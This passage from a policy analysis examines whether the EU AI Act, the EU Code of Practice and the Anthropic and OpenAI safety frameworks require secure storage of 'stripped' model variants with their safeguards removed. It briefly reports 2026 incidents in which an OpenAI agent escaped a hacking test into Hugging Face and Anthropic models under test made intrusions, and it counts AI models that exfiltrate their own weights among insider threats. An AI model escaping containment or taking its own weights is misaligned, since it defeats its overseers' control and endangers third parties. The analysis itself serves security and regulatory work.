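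On that view, coverage depends on how the company uses the parent model. A variant is probably covered if the company's European staff already use the parent for ordinary work, but it is not covered if the parent is still under test. The variant's own use could also affect whether it is covered. For example, a developer might have a helpful-only model write harmful examples to train the classifiers that guard its product. This goes beyond testing and comes close to an internal process that is "essential for providing a product".

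### The Commission's position after the 2026 incidents

The dispute took on practical importance in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models under test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubted the Act applied to tests before a market launch. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if the model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

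The text of the Act gives little support for applying it to an unreleased model that escapes during testing. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and has no exception for tests that go wrong. The closest is its exception for testing in real-world conditions, but a developer that tried to keep a model in a closed environment did not set out to test it in the real world. The Commission would have a stronger case if the escaped model, or an earlier version from the same pre-training run, was already on the market.

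The official's reasoning suggests that a stripped variant stolen during testing and then used against European targets would come under the Act. But the Act would begin to apply only after the theft, which a security duty is meant to prevent. A cautious developer would have to secure the variant from the start, because it could not know in advance whether the variant would stay excluded.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials who said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. They did so while it was unsettled whether the Act covers unreleased variants, and their contact with the Commission doesn't mean either company accepts that the Act applies.

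### When an outside evaluator does the fine-tuning

Evaluators sometimes make stripped variants by fine-tuning another developer's model. The Commission treats a company as the provider of a model it has modified only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

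Hardly any evaluation comes near this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion weights on 10 million tokens would then take

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

roughly 140,000 times less than the limit.

Compute is a poor measure of whether modifying a model should make someone its provider. The test is meant to capture significant changes in systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals is arguably such a change, but it can be done with a few dollars of fine-tuning, far below the compute threshold. The Commission calls the threshold only indicative, which leaves it room to treat such a modifier as a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold more firmly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider,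 and an evaluator could reasonably rely on that.

An evaluator that keeps its variant in the laboratory can also argue that it is not a provider, because a provider must place the model on the market. A developer that lends a model to a European evaluator does not clearly place it on the market either. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product law, which Pistillo quotes, supplying a product makes it available only if the product is meant for end use on the EU market, and testing is not end use.

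Responsibility for the variant therefore depends mostly on the evaluator's relationship with the developer. If the evaluator works on the developer's behalf, the Commission treats the fine-tuning as part of the developer's model lifecycle, so the developer must ensure that the variant is secure. The same may be true if the evaluator fine-tunes through the developer's online service, because the Commission takes into account who controls the weights. Article 55 probably imposes no security duty on an independent laboratory that downloads an open-weight model and tunes it towards a dangerous task, because the laboratory stays below the threshold, sells nothing and acts for nobody else.

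### What signing the Code proves

Where Article 55 does apply, most large developers use the Code to show that they comply. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator has to show why it falls short. The Code gives no such presumption, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) points out. A signatory could therefore follow the Code and still, in principle, breach the Act.

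Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce fines for companies that have kept their commitments. It lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere and IBM. The safety chapter has little practical effect for many of them, because it applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. No Chinese developer of leading open-weight models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026 either, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

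A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission expects the company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for example by comparing them with the Code's. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The guidelines specifically mention changes a company makes to a model over its lifecycle, so a non-signatory may have to account for its stripped variants in more detail than a signatory.

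### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. An order to improve security could matter a great deal for a variant that was never on the market, though an order to withdraw it would have little effect.

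The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One group of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission had found their voluntary accounts of the summer's incidents insufficient. As of mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty on either company. The requests may still reveal how the companies protect models during tests, which the Commission would need to know before bringing a case about a stripped variant.

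The year's changes to the rules have not settled whether the Act covers unreleased variants. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of the amendments described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) concerns internal models or testing before release. The AI Office has also published answers to frequent questions about general-purpose models. The topics listed in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* include fine-tuning by other companies and the reporting of serious incidents, but not a developer's own unreleased models. According to CADE, the AI Office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects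 to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. Any early answer on stripped variants may therefore come in private correspondence that other developers cannot read.

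## What does the EU Code of Practice require for these variants?

A developer that has signed the Code must protect the weights of its stripped variants from theft and leakage, normally to the same standard as the weights of the model it sells. The Code sets no stricter standard for variants as such, but a variant that is more dangerous than its parent can need stronger protection. These conclusions depend on the Code's definition of "model" and on its security commitment, Commitment 6.

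### Which versions count as "the model"

In the Code's glossary, the basic meaning of "model" is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The glossary adds that the same model can exist in many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. Every type of stripped variant is a version in this sense, even a safeguards-off configuration, which has the same weights but different mitigations.

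"Model" refers to the relevant version or versions, "as the context requires". In rules on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, it generally refers to all the versions that together make up the risk. Under the glossary, these include the most advanced versions, corresponding versions with limited or no mitigations, and versions in wide use. A helpful-only version of a developer's best model is an obvious example of a version with limited mitigations. Because the glossary defines "including" to mean that a list is only a minimum, a developer can't leave out a dangerous version merely because the list doesn't mention it.

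This broad meaning extends to security, since the glossary counts security mitigations among the mitigations of systemic risk.

In comparisons between models, however, "model" means a single version. The glossary gives Commitment 6 as an example, presumably because that commitment compares a developer's model with openly available ones. Even if "model" meant a single version throughout Commitment 6, a developer would have to protect every version, not only the one it sells, because the commitment requires protection for a signatory's "models", in the plural, and each version would count as one.

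The words "as the context requires" leave little room for argument. Under the Code's recital on interpretation, signatories agree to read the Code in light of its purpose, with a focus on systemic risk, and leaving the least safeguarded version unprotected would work against that purpose. Appendix 3.4 also requires developers to take security measures suited to the risk created by giving testers access to such versions. Commitment 6 therefore clearly applies to a current helpful-only or refusal-removed version of a leading model.

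The case for requiring protection is less firm for old snapshots. A helpful-only snapshot from early in post-training may be much less capable than the finished model, and its developer could argue that it neither corresponds to the most advanced version nor adds to the overall risk. That argument is hard to make if the developer used the snapshot in place of the finished model in safety tests, as Anthropic did for some of its biology tests of Mythos 5.1. A snapshot similar enough to the finished model to replace it in those tests is probably similar enough to need protection.

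Such doubts could be resolved without a court case. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting also urge the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply.

### Commitment 6 and its exemption

Commitment 6, which closely follows Article 55 of the Act, requires adequate cybersecurity for models and their physical infrastructure throughout the lifecycle. Adequate means that the remaining risk from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release is acceptable under the criteria in the developer's own safety framework. If it is not, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to reduce the risk before it continues developing or using the model. A developer that cannot yet protect an uplift-tuned variant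 should therefore improve its security before making one.

The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it doesn't stop when the test is over.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption follows the marginal-risk argument. Because it depends on a comparison between specific versions, a developer has to check each variant separately. The open model in the comparison is also a single version, and it may be a fine-tuned copy that a third party has posted online.

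The Code doesn't explain how to make the comparison. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a biology test and 70 on a hacking test, while a closed model scores 65 and 55. The closed model is weaker on average but stronger in biology, and it is unclear from the text whether that makes it "inferior". Appendix 2.2 of the Code is more careful. It lets a developer do less testing on a model that is as safe as an earlier one, but only if the new model doesn't score higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences and with a margin for uncertainty.

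A similar test would make sense for the exemption. The closed model in the example would then need protection, because a thief could get biological help from it that no open model provides. The purposive reading in the Code's recitals supports this, but a developer could object that the drafters wrote a detailed test for one comparison and left it out of the other.

The exemption depends on a model's capabilities, including any that its refusals hide, so a developer cannot claim it using scores that refusals have lowered. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards hardly changed a model's accuracy on hazardous subjects, so a helpful-only variant and its parent will usually either both be exempt or both need protection.

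The leading closed models cannot currently qualify for the exemption, because the open model Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models at hacking in July 2026. The exemption matters more to developers just behind the leaders, who may gain it when a rival publishes the weights of a stronger model. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, so a version that has become exempt should stay exempt unless its developer improves it. The exemption appears only in the Code, not in Article 55.

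### The attackers a developer must plan for

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections must withstand. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects.

The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the developer's organisation. A smaller team with good AI agents might also qualify, because the comparison is about capability rather than headcount.

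Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have joined as staff, as well as AI models that exfiltrate their own weights. The glossary also includes accidental leaks in this category.

The Code does not name states as attackers, so the developer must decide whether to expect an attack from one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, identified about 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's weights. About a dozen of them are probably beyond non-state attackers but feasible for states. A developer that expects a state to try must defend against all of these, and a developer of one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to explain why it expects no such attempt.

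The RAND report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker summarises SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against crime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 as protection for a company that a state has made a priority target. The Code's minimum, a well-equipped team of ten plus insiders, is therefore close to SL3. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, as SL5 requires, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

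A developer must consider the current and expected capabilities of its models when it sets its security goal. If "models" is meant broadly here, that includes an uplift-tuned variant. A developer whose released model would interest only criminals may have to plan for attacks by a state once it has trained a variant that is much better at designing pathogens or breaking into networks.

### What the developer must do with the weights

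To meet the Security Goal, Measure 6.2 requires the protections in Appendix 4. The main protections are in Appendix 4.2, which covers "unreleased model parameters". The final Code doesn't define "unreleased", but the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defined unreleased weights as those the developer has not made publicly available for download. If the word keeps that meaning, it includes the weights of a model sold online, because customers use the model without receiving the file. Appendix 4.2 would then apply equally to a closed model and its stripped variants, whether or not the model has been launched.

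The Code requires the developer to keep a secure internal record of every device and location where it stores weights. This may be the hardest requirement to meet for variants, because one round of testing can produce several snapshots, an adapter for each dangerous subject and further copies on the testers' machines. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. The Code doesn't require this, but a shorter record is easier to keep accurate.

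*Alerts on copying.* Devices that store weights need access controls and an alarm that goes off if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. An alarm that reacts only to very large transfers could miss an adapter. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes. An adapter about 0.8% of its size, as in the earlier example, takes up about 6 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick.

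The developer must also encrypt weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security. It should keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to stop software from reading them out. The Code does not require a separate key for each variant, but using one would let the developer give one group of staff access to the released model and a much smaller group access to the variant.

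Weights have to be decrypted before a computer can run the model. Under Appendix 4.2, the developer may decrypt them only for legitimate use and only in temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This affects making a variant as well as using it. Fine-tuning programs commonly save their progress to disk in case of a crash, and each saved copy is a usable version of the variant unless the program encrypts it first.

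*Confidential computing* protects the weights while the model is running. The processor keeps them in a sealed area of memory that even the server's administrator cannot read, and it proves which software it is running before it receives the key. The Code requires this only "as appropriate". Nevo and colleagues made it one of their urgent priorities but considered it harder to implement than the others. Evaluations may make it harder still, because Appendix 3.4 provides for testers to see a model's internal signals where appropriate, and the sealed area would have to release those signals without exposing the weights.

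Finally, the developer must let only staff who need physical access into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and must regularly inspect these sites for unauthorised people and devices. They include any laboratory that holds a copy of a variant for testing, even one that looks like an ordinary office.

The other parts of Appendix 4 apply more to the whole company than to any one file. Appendix 4.1 covers basic network protection: strong passwords, multi-factor login, separate guest networks, filters for fraudulent emails, rules on removable media and regular software updates. Appendix 4.3 covers access through software, and Appendix 4.4 covers the vetting of staff. Appendix 4.5 requires developers to check that their defences work. They must have staff attack the company's own systems, test the integrity of personnel, reward outsiders who report flaws, install tools that detect intrusions,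 and keep a team ready to respond. If they lack the expertise to review their own security, they must get independent reviews.

A signatory must describe its Security Goal, its protections and how they meet the goal in its Model Report, the safety document it gives the AI Office when it places a model on the market. Measure 7.1 also requires the report to describe the versions that the developer sells or uses, including how their mitigations differ. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the developer itself, so a helpful-only version used in testing should probably appear in the report. The AI Office would then know that the version exists and could ask how the developer stores it.

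### The same protection or more?

Most of Appendix 4 is flexible. Each item pairs an objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying, with a listed way of achieving it. A developer may replace the listed method with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its Model Report. For a small adapter, it might rely on a locked-down machine with no outside connection instead of alerts for copying.

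Developers may also introduce the protections in stages as a model's capabilities grow. Early snapshots can therefore have fewer protections than the finished model, because they are less capable. Staging makes little difference for a helpful-only version of a finished model, which is about as capable as its parent. An uplift-tuned variant may need the next stage of protection sooner, because the extra training increases its capabilities.

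No provision of Commitment 6 or Appendix 4 requires stronger protection for a version merely because it has fewer safeguards. Stronger protection can still follow from the requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable. Take the invented figures from the earlier example, in which theft of the parent would do 1,000 units of harm, theft of the helpful-only variant 1,010 and theft of the uplift-tuned variant 1,300. If the developer accepts an expected harm of 20 units a year from the theft of any one version, it must keep the yearly chance of theft below these limits:

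- parent: 20 / 1,000 = 2%
- helpful-only variant: 20 / 1,010 = 1.98%
- uplift-tuned variant: 20 / 1,300 = 1.54%

The difference between the parent and the helpful-only variant is too small to matter in practice, but the uplift-tuned variant's theft risk must be almost a quarter lower than the parent's. Nobody can estimate theft risk to a fraction of a percent, but the comparison shows why the parent's level of protection is enough for the helpful-only variant and may be too little for the uplift-tuned one.

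A developer could object that this interpretation adds a stricter standard that the Code's drafters chose not to include. The Code's recital on proportionality weakens this objection because it ties the degree of mitigation to the degree of risk. But each developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework, and if those criteria are loose, the protections around its released model may satisfy them for every variant too.

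### How the drafts changed

Earlier drafts were more explicit about the level of security required and which model versions needed it. The European Commission dates the second draft to December 2024, and the third followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | RAND SL3 | RAND SL3 or equivalent | Protection against the ten-person team and insiders |
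| Stronger attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects states to attack | At least SL4 or equivalent required if the developer foresees attackers of that class | Part of the Security Goal if the developer expects them |
| Listed protections | Required | Examples only | Required unless the developer uses an equivalent |
| Versions | All versions and copies of unreleased weights | Whole lifecycle, with priority according to risk | All relevant versions, through the definition of "model" |
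| Training data and methods | Unreleased "associated assets" such as algorithmic insights | Associated assets, including training data and code | Not in Appendix 4.2 |
| Exemption for models weaker than an open one | None | None | Yes |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have left little doubt that its security measures covered stripped variants. Measure 12.6 applied them to "all versions and copies" of unreleased weights, from before training until the developer deleted or published the weights. It also proposed tracking the percentage of versions and copies with the protections in place, with a target of 100%.

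That wording was gone by the third draft. The drafters explained that, after receiving comments about proportionality, they wanted to let developers prioritize riskier versions, such as later snapshots over earlier ones. This reason is narrower than a decision to leave test versions out, which is how a developer might read the change. A helpful-only version of a finished model would rank high on risk. The final glossary then included versions with limited mitigations in its definition of "model", although the security measures in the second and third drafts had not mentioned them.

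The third draft would have required developers to give outside researchers access to models such as helpful-only versions after release, and it allowed stricter entry criteria because of "the increased sensitivity of these models". But for storage, it set the same minimum, SL3, for all unreleased weights.

The final Code contains no RAND level. It mentions the RAND report once, in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that developers can compare their protections with. One reason for the change may be that the levels were a poor fit for a legal text, since Nevo and colleagues wrote that they did not intend them as a standard. Another may be that the levels were hard to meet. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk estimated, without public data, that most leading developers were only finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The third draft described, as an example, a model so capable at hacking that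 it would need SL4, and stated that the necessary protections did not yet exist.

Removing the SL3 name changed the minimum less in practice than it suggests, because the ten-person team is close to SL3. For stripped variants, the larger change is the loss of protection for associated assets, such as the specialist data used to tune a variant for uplift. The third draft expressly covered these assets, but Appendix 4.2 of the final Code protects only the weights, although Recital 115 of the Act still mentions algorithms and data sets.

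### Five cases

| Variant | Does Commitment 6 cover it? | What it means in practice | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version of a closed frontier model | Yes | The same protection as the parent | Firm |
| Uplift-tuned version that overtakes the best open model, although its parent does not | Yes, even though the parent is exempt | Protection for the variant alone | Fairly firm |
| Unreleased uplift-tuned version of an open-weight model | Yes, unless some open model is more capable | Protection for the variant, none for the parent | Moderate |
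| Adapter stored alone | Probably | Lighter protection if the parent is secure, full protection if it is not | Moderate |
| Safeguards-off configuration | Yes, but there is no separate file to protect | The parent's protection, plus control over who can use the configuration | Firm |

All five assume that the parent is a model with systemic risk and that the Act applies to it.

A helpful-only version of a closed frontier model is the simplest case. The glossary's list describes it almost exactly, and no open model is good enough for the exemption to apply. A developer that keeps its commercial model in a hardened data centre but the helpful-only version on an ordinary research server is very probably breaching its commitment.

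The exemption applies to each version separately, so an uplift-tuned version can lose it while its parent keeps it. Suppose that the best open model scores 60 on a virology test, the parent 50 and the tuned version 70, and that the open model also beats the parent at everything else. The parent is exempt and the tuned version is not. The developer could claim an exemption for the tuned version only by reading "capabilities" as general ability, because the open model still beats it at everything except virology. That reading would defeat the purpose of the commitment for the very versions that developers train to be dangerous.

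Storing this variant as an adapter loses its usual advantage, because the Code lets the developer keep the exempt parent on a poorly protected server, from which a thief might easily take it. The thief would then need only the adapter to have the working variant, so the adapter needs the full protection of Appendix 4.2.

OpenAI's biology-tuned gpt-oss was *an unreleased uplift-tuned version of an open-weight model*. If Commitment 6 treats each version as a model, publishing the original weights does not end the duty to secure the tuned ones. The purpose of the commitment also favours coverage, because a thief could not get whatever the tuning added from the published weights. The developer's best argument against coverage is that the duty ends once a model's weights are public, and the original gpt-oss weights are public. This case is less certain than the others because the sentence that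 ends the duty is not itself a comparison between models.

The developer may then be exempt after all. Open models at the end of 2026 are much stronger than those available when an August 2025 variant was made, at least in hacking, where Kimi K3 is far ahead of gpt-oss. The developer would still have to check whether any open model is better in biology.

*An adapter stored alone* most naturally counts as "model parameters", although the Code does not mention adapters. Nevo and colleagues use "weights" for all the learnable parameters that training produces, and an adapter consists of such parameters. A developer could argue that an adapter is not a version of a model because it cannot answer a question by itself. That is true of the file but not of the variant, which consists of the adapter and the parent together. The developer would have a stronger case if it accepted that the adapter needs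 protection and argued for less of it. Lighter measures may meet the objectives when the parent is closed and well guarded in a separate place, but not when the parent is open.

*A safeguards-off configuration* uses the parent model's weights, so encrypting and registering those weights already does everything Appendix 4.2 can do to protect it. The danger is that someone without permission turns the classifiers off or reaches a server where they are already off. Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access as well as theft, so a developer that fully protects the weights but lets any engineer turn off the classifiers has not met it.

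## Do company safety frameworks cover stripped variants?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks set no separate security standard for stripped variants. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities in a model call for which protections. Both companies use stripped variants to judge how dangerous a model is, and the protections they then apply to the model usually cover the variant too. The frameworks are less clear about variants that are untested or more dangerous than their parent model. The protections they require are weakest against the company's own staff.

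METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed company safety frameworks. Companies adopted them voluntarily, though some US state laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have frameworks with their own thresholds and definitions, so the answers for Anthropic and OpenAI may not apply to them.

### How a test on a variant sets the parent's protection

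A company safety framework sets thresholds, which are capabilities that would make a model seriously dangerous. The company tests new models against these thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The tests should approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them on a version that hardly ever refuses, which "may require a separate model variant". Staff collect the scores in a report, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a classification, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework lists the security controls required for a model classified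 as High.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, similarly told testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, and so to test it without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

Both procedures use the variant to test capability, then apply the resulting classification to the parent model the company plans to release. Neither text explicitly requires the same security for the variant, but it is hard to read them otherwise. If the helpful-only variant scores above the threshold, the company protects the parent because of that result. Protecting only the parent would leave the one version shown to reach the threshold unprotected.

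This reasoning works when the variant and its parent have about the same abilities, as helpful-only variants and their parents usually do. It doesn't cover the time before the test, and it fails when further training has made the variant more capable than its parent.

### What the documents cover

Each company has two relevant documents. Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy with a complete rewrite in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

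| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a "model"? | No definition | No definition | No definition; the framework applies to "deployments" that might reach a threshold | Models that California's frontier AI law or the EU AI Act covers |
| What triggers stronger weight security? | A threshold that the model has reached, or that Anthropic cannot rule out | Thresholds, but the strongest measures are only recommendations | High, or a forecast of Critical; at Critical, development stops until OpenAI has set standards | No trigger; the same controls apply to all covered models |
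| Does it name unreleased or safeguard-free versions? | Safeguard-free versions for testing, and reduced-safeguard versions for trusted users | Some internal models; no safeguard-free versions | A low-refusal version for testing, and some internal agents | "Unreleased model weights"; no safeguard-free versions |
| Which insiders are in scope? | Employees without access to systems that process weights | Insiders in general, through planned monitoring; everyone up to the CEO in a recommendation | "Internal adversaries", with no definition | Employees and contractors |

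The Code's glossary specifies whether a stripped variant counts as part of the model, but readers of the company frameworks have to infer this from the surrounding rules.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and what replaced it

Anthropic's 2025 policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard if, among other things, it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against theft of the weights by most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It did not require protection against states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

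Several of its rules fit stripped variants well. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the ASL-3 protections were in place. A helpful-only copy on a server counts as stored even if no one deploys it. If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it could use an interim measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If interim measures also failed, it had to delete the weights. Anthropic also had to document how the relevant models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would matter for a variant on an outside evaluator's machines.

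The standard was much weaker against insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic limited its insider coverage to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people who have no access to systems that process model weights and cannot request it. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as a "sophisticated" insider regardless of skill and fell outside the standard. An engineer who fine-tunes a refusal-removed variant normally needs access to the machines that process its weights, so the standard would not normally have covered that engineer.

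Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The biological danger it had in mind was that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. The claim about employees is doubtful, because a single employee who posts the weights online makes them available to everyone. But this problem applies to the parent model as much as to its stripped variants, since anyone who gets the leaked parent can easily strip its safeguards.

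Anthropic planned defences against these insiders even though its standard left them out. The plans, which it published in 2024 and described as non-binding, include approval by more than one person before anyone gets access to weights, access that expires, research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and fake weights planted as traps for intruders (Anthropic, 2026). Each of these measures would make theft harder for someone with a legitimate reason to work on a variant.

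Version 3.4 instead lists, for each threshold, Anthropic's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It explains the change as a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer stops to build protections while others carry on. For models that help with biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry recommendation for models that could replace rare weapons experts is stricter, roughly SL4 on RAND's scale.

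The new version omits the rule about storing models, the explicit instruction to test without safety mechanisms, and the list of attackers that ASL-3 must withstand. Anthropic still tests helpful-only versions, as its work on Mythos 5.1 showed, but the 2025 text gave outsiders a firmer basis for insisting that these versions be stored securely.

Version 3.4 describes the insider problem more accurately than its predecessor. It recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It also recommends that developers account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" and for people who modify models without permission. A helpful-only variant fits the first description, and an employee who makes one without permission fits the second. The recommended measures include a usage policy for staff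 and controls that would bind even the chief executive and the engineers with the most access.

But the recommendation applies only at the threshold for automated research and development. For now, Anthropic uses AI research to measure that threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress in the field. A model could give dangerous help with pathogens long before it met either condition. At the two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, the recommendations concern harm through "product surfaces" or stolen weights, so they don't cover an employee who asks a helpful-only variant for a weapon design.

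In two situations, Anthropic would have to go beyond its own plans for a model at the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it must require a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection. It must delay development as needed in either case. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

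Anthropic's plans at that threshold include an "eyes on everything" system, which would collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff. If the logs cover evaluations, the system could catch an employee misusing a variant. But the details of such plans are in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public but "not hard commitments".

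Outsiders may also learn little about how Anthropic stores a particular variant. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe the protections around each model in scope. They must cover every publicly deployed model, but they must cover an internally deployed model only if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. A variant tuned to design pathogens could be Anthropic's most dangerous model and still meet neither condition. Anthropic can include such a variant voluntarily, and its plan to maintain ASL-3 protections would still apply if it left the variant out.

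### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against malicious users before a High model is released externally, but it requires "appropriate security controls" while the model is still in development. The earlier security requirement matters for stripped variants because developers often make them before release. The controls include encryption, separated networks, strong login checks, and access only for people whose work requires it. OpenAI designs them to protect against internal as well as external adversaries and, unlike Anthropic in 2025, does not exclude staff who handle weights. The framework also requires access to be strictly limited "for all models", especially High ones.

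The scope rules are less helpful. The framework applies to a "new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not address. Its examples are models for external release, powerful agents (including some that only staff use), significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, and updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. A variant made for a two-week test is hard to fit under any of these. OpenAI can also choose to assess a mid-development version if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The Safety Advisory Group decides cases where coverage is ambiguous.

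The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to naming stripped variants. It commits OpenAI to encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people for "unreleased model weights". It also limits who can use those weights through an interface and requires OpenAI to screen and train both employees and contractors. The controls do not depend on any capability threshold, so they apply to a covered variant from the day OpenAI makes it.

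Whether OpenAI's framework covers a stripped variant depends on the parent model. The framework is OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the EU's Code, which supports reading "model" as the Code does, to include versions with few safeguards. On that reading, the framework covers a helpful-only version of a model already on sale. But it limits its risk processes to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. The word "unreleased" does not remove that limit if it also applies to the weights of a model sold online, as it does in the Code's third draft. A variant of a model still in development may therefore fall outside the framework, much as it may fall outside the EU AI Act.

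### The gap between building and classifying a variant

A rule that bases security requirements on a test result cannot set those requirements for a variant before the test is over. Developers need the variant to run the test, so a dangerous version may exist for weeks before anyone formally knows how dangerous it is.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month after a model became notably more capable. If testing could not show the model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. This precaution applied only from the time of the decision rather than from the first training step. OpenAI's framework sets no fixed deadline for finishing an assessment, but the company promises to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

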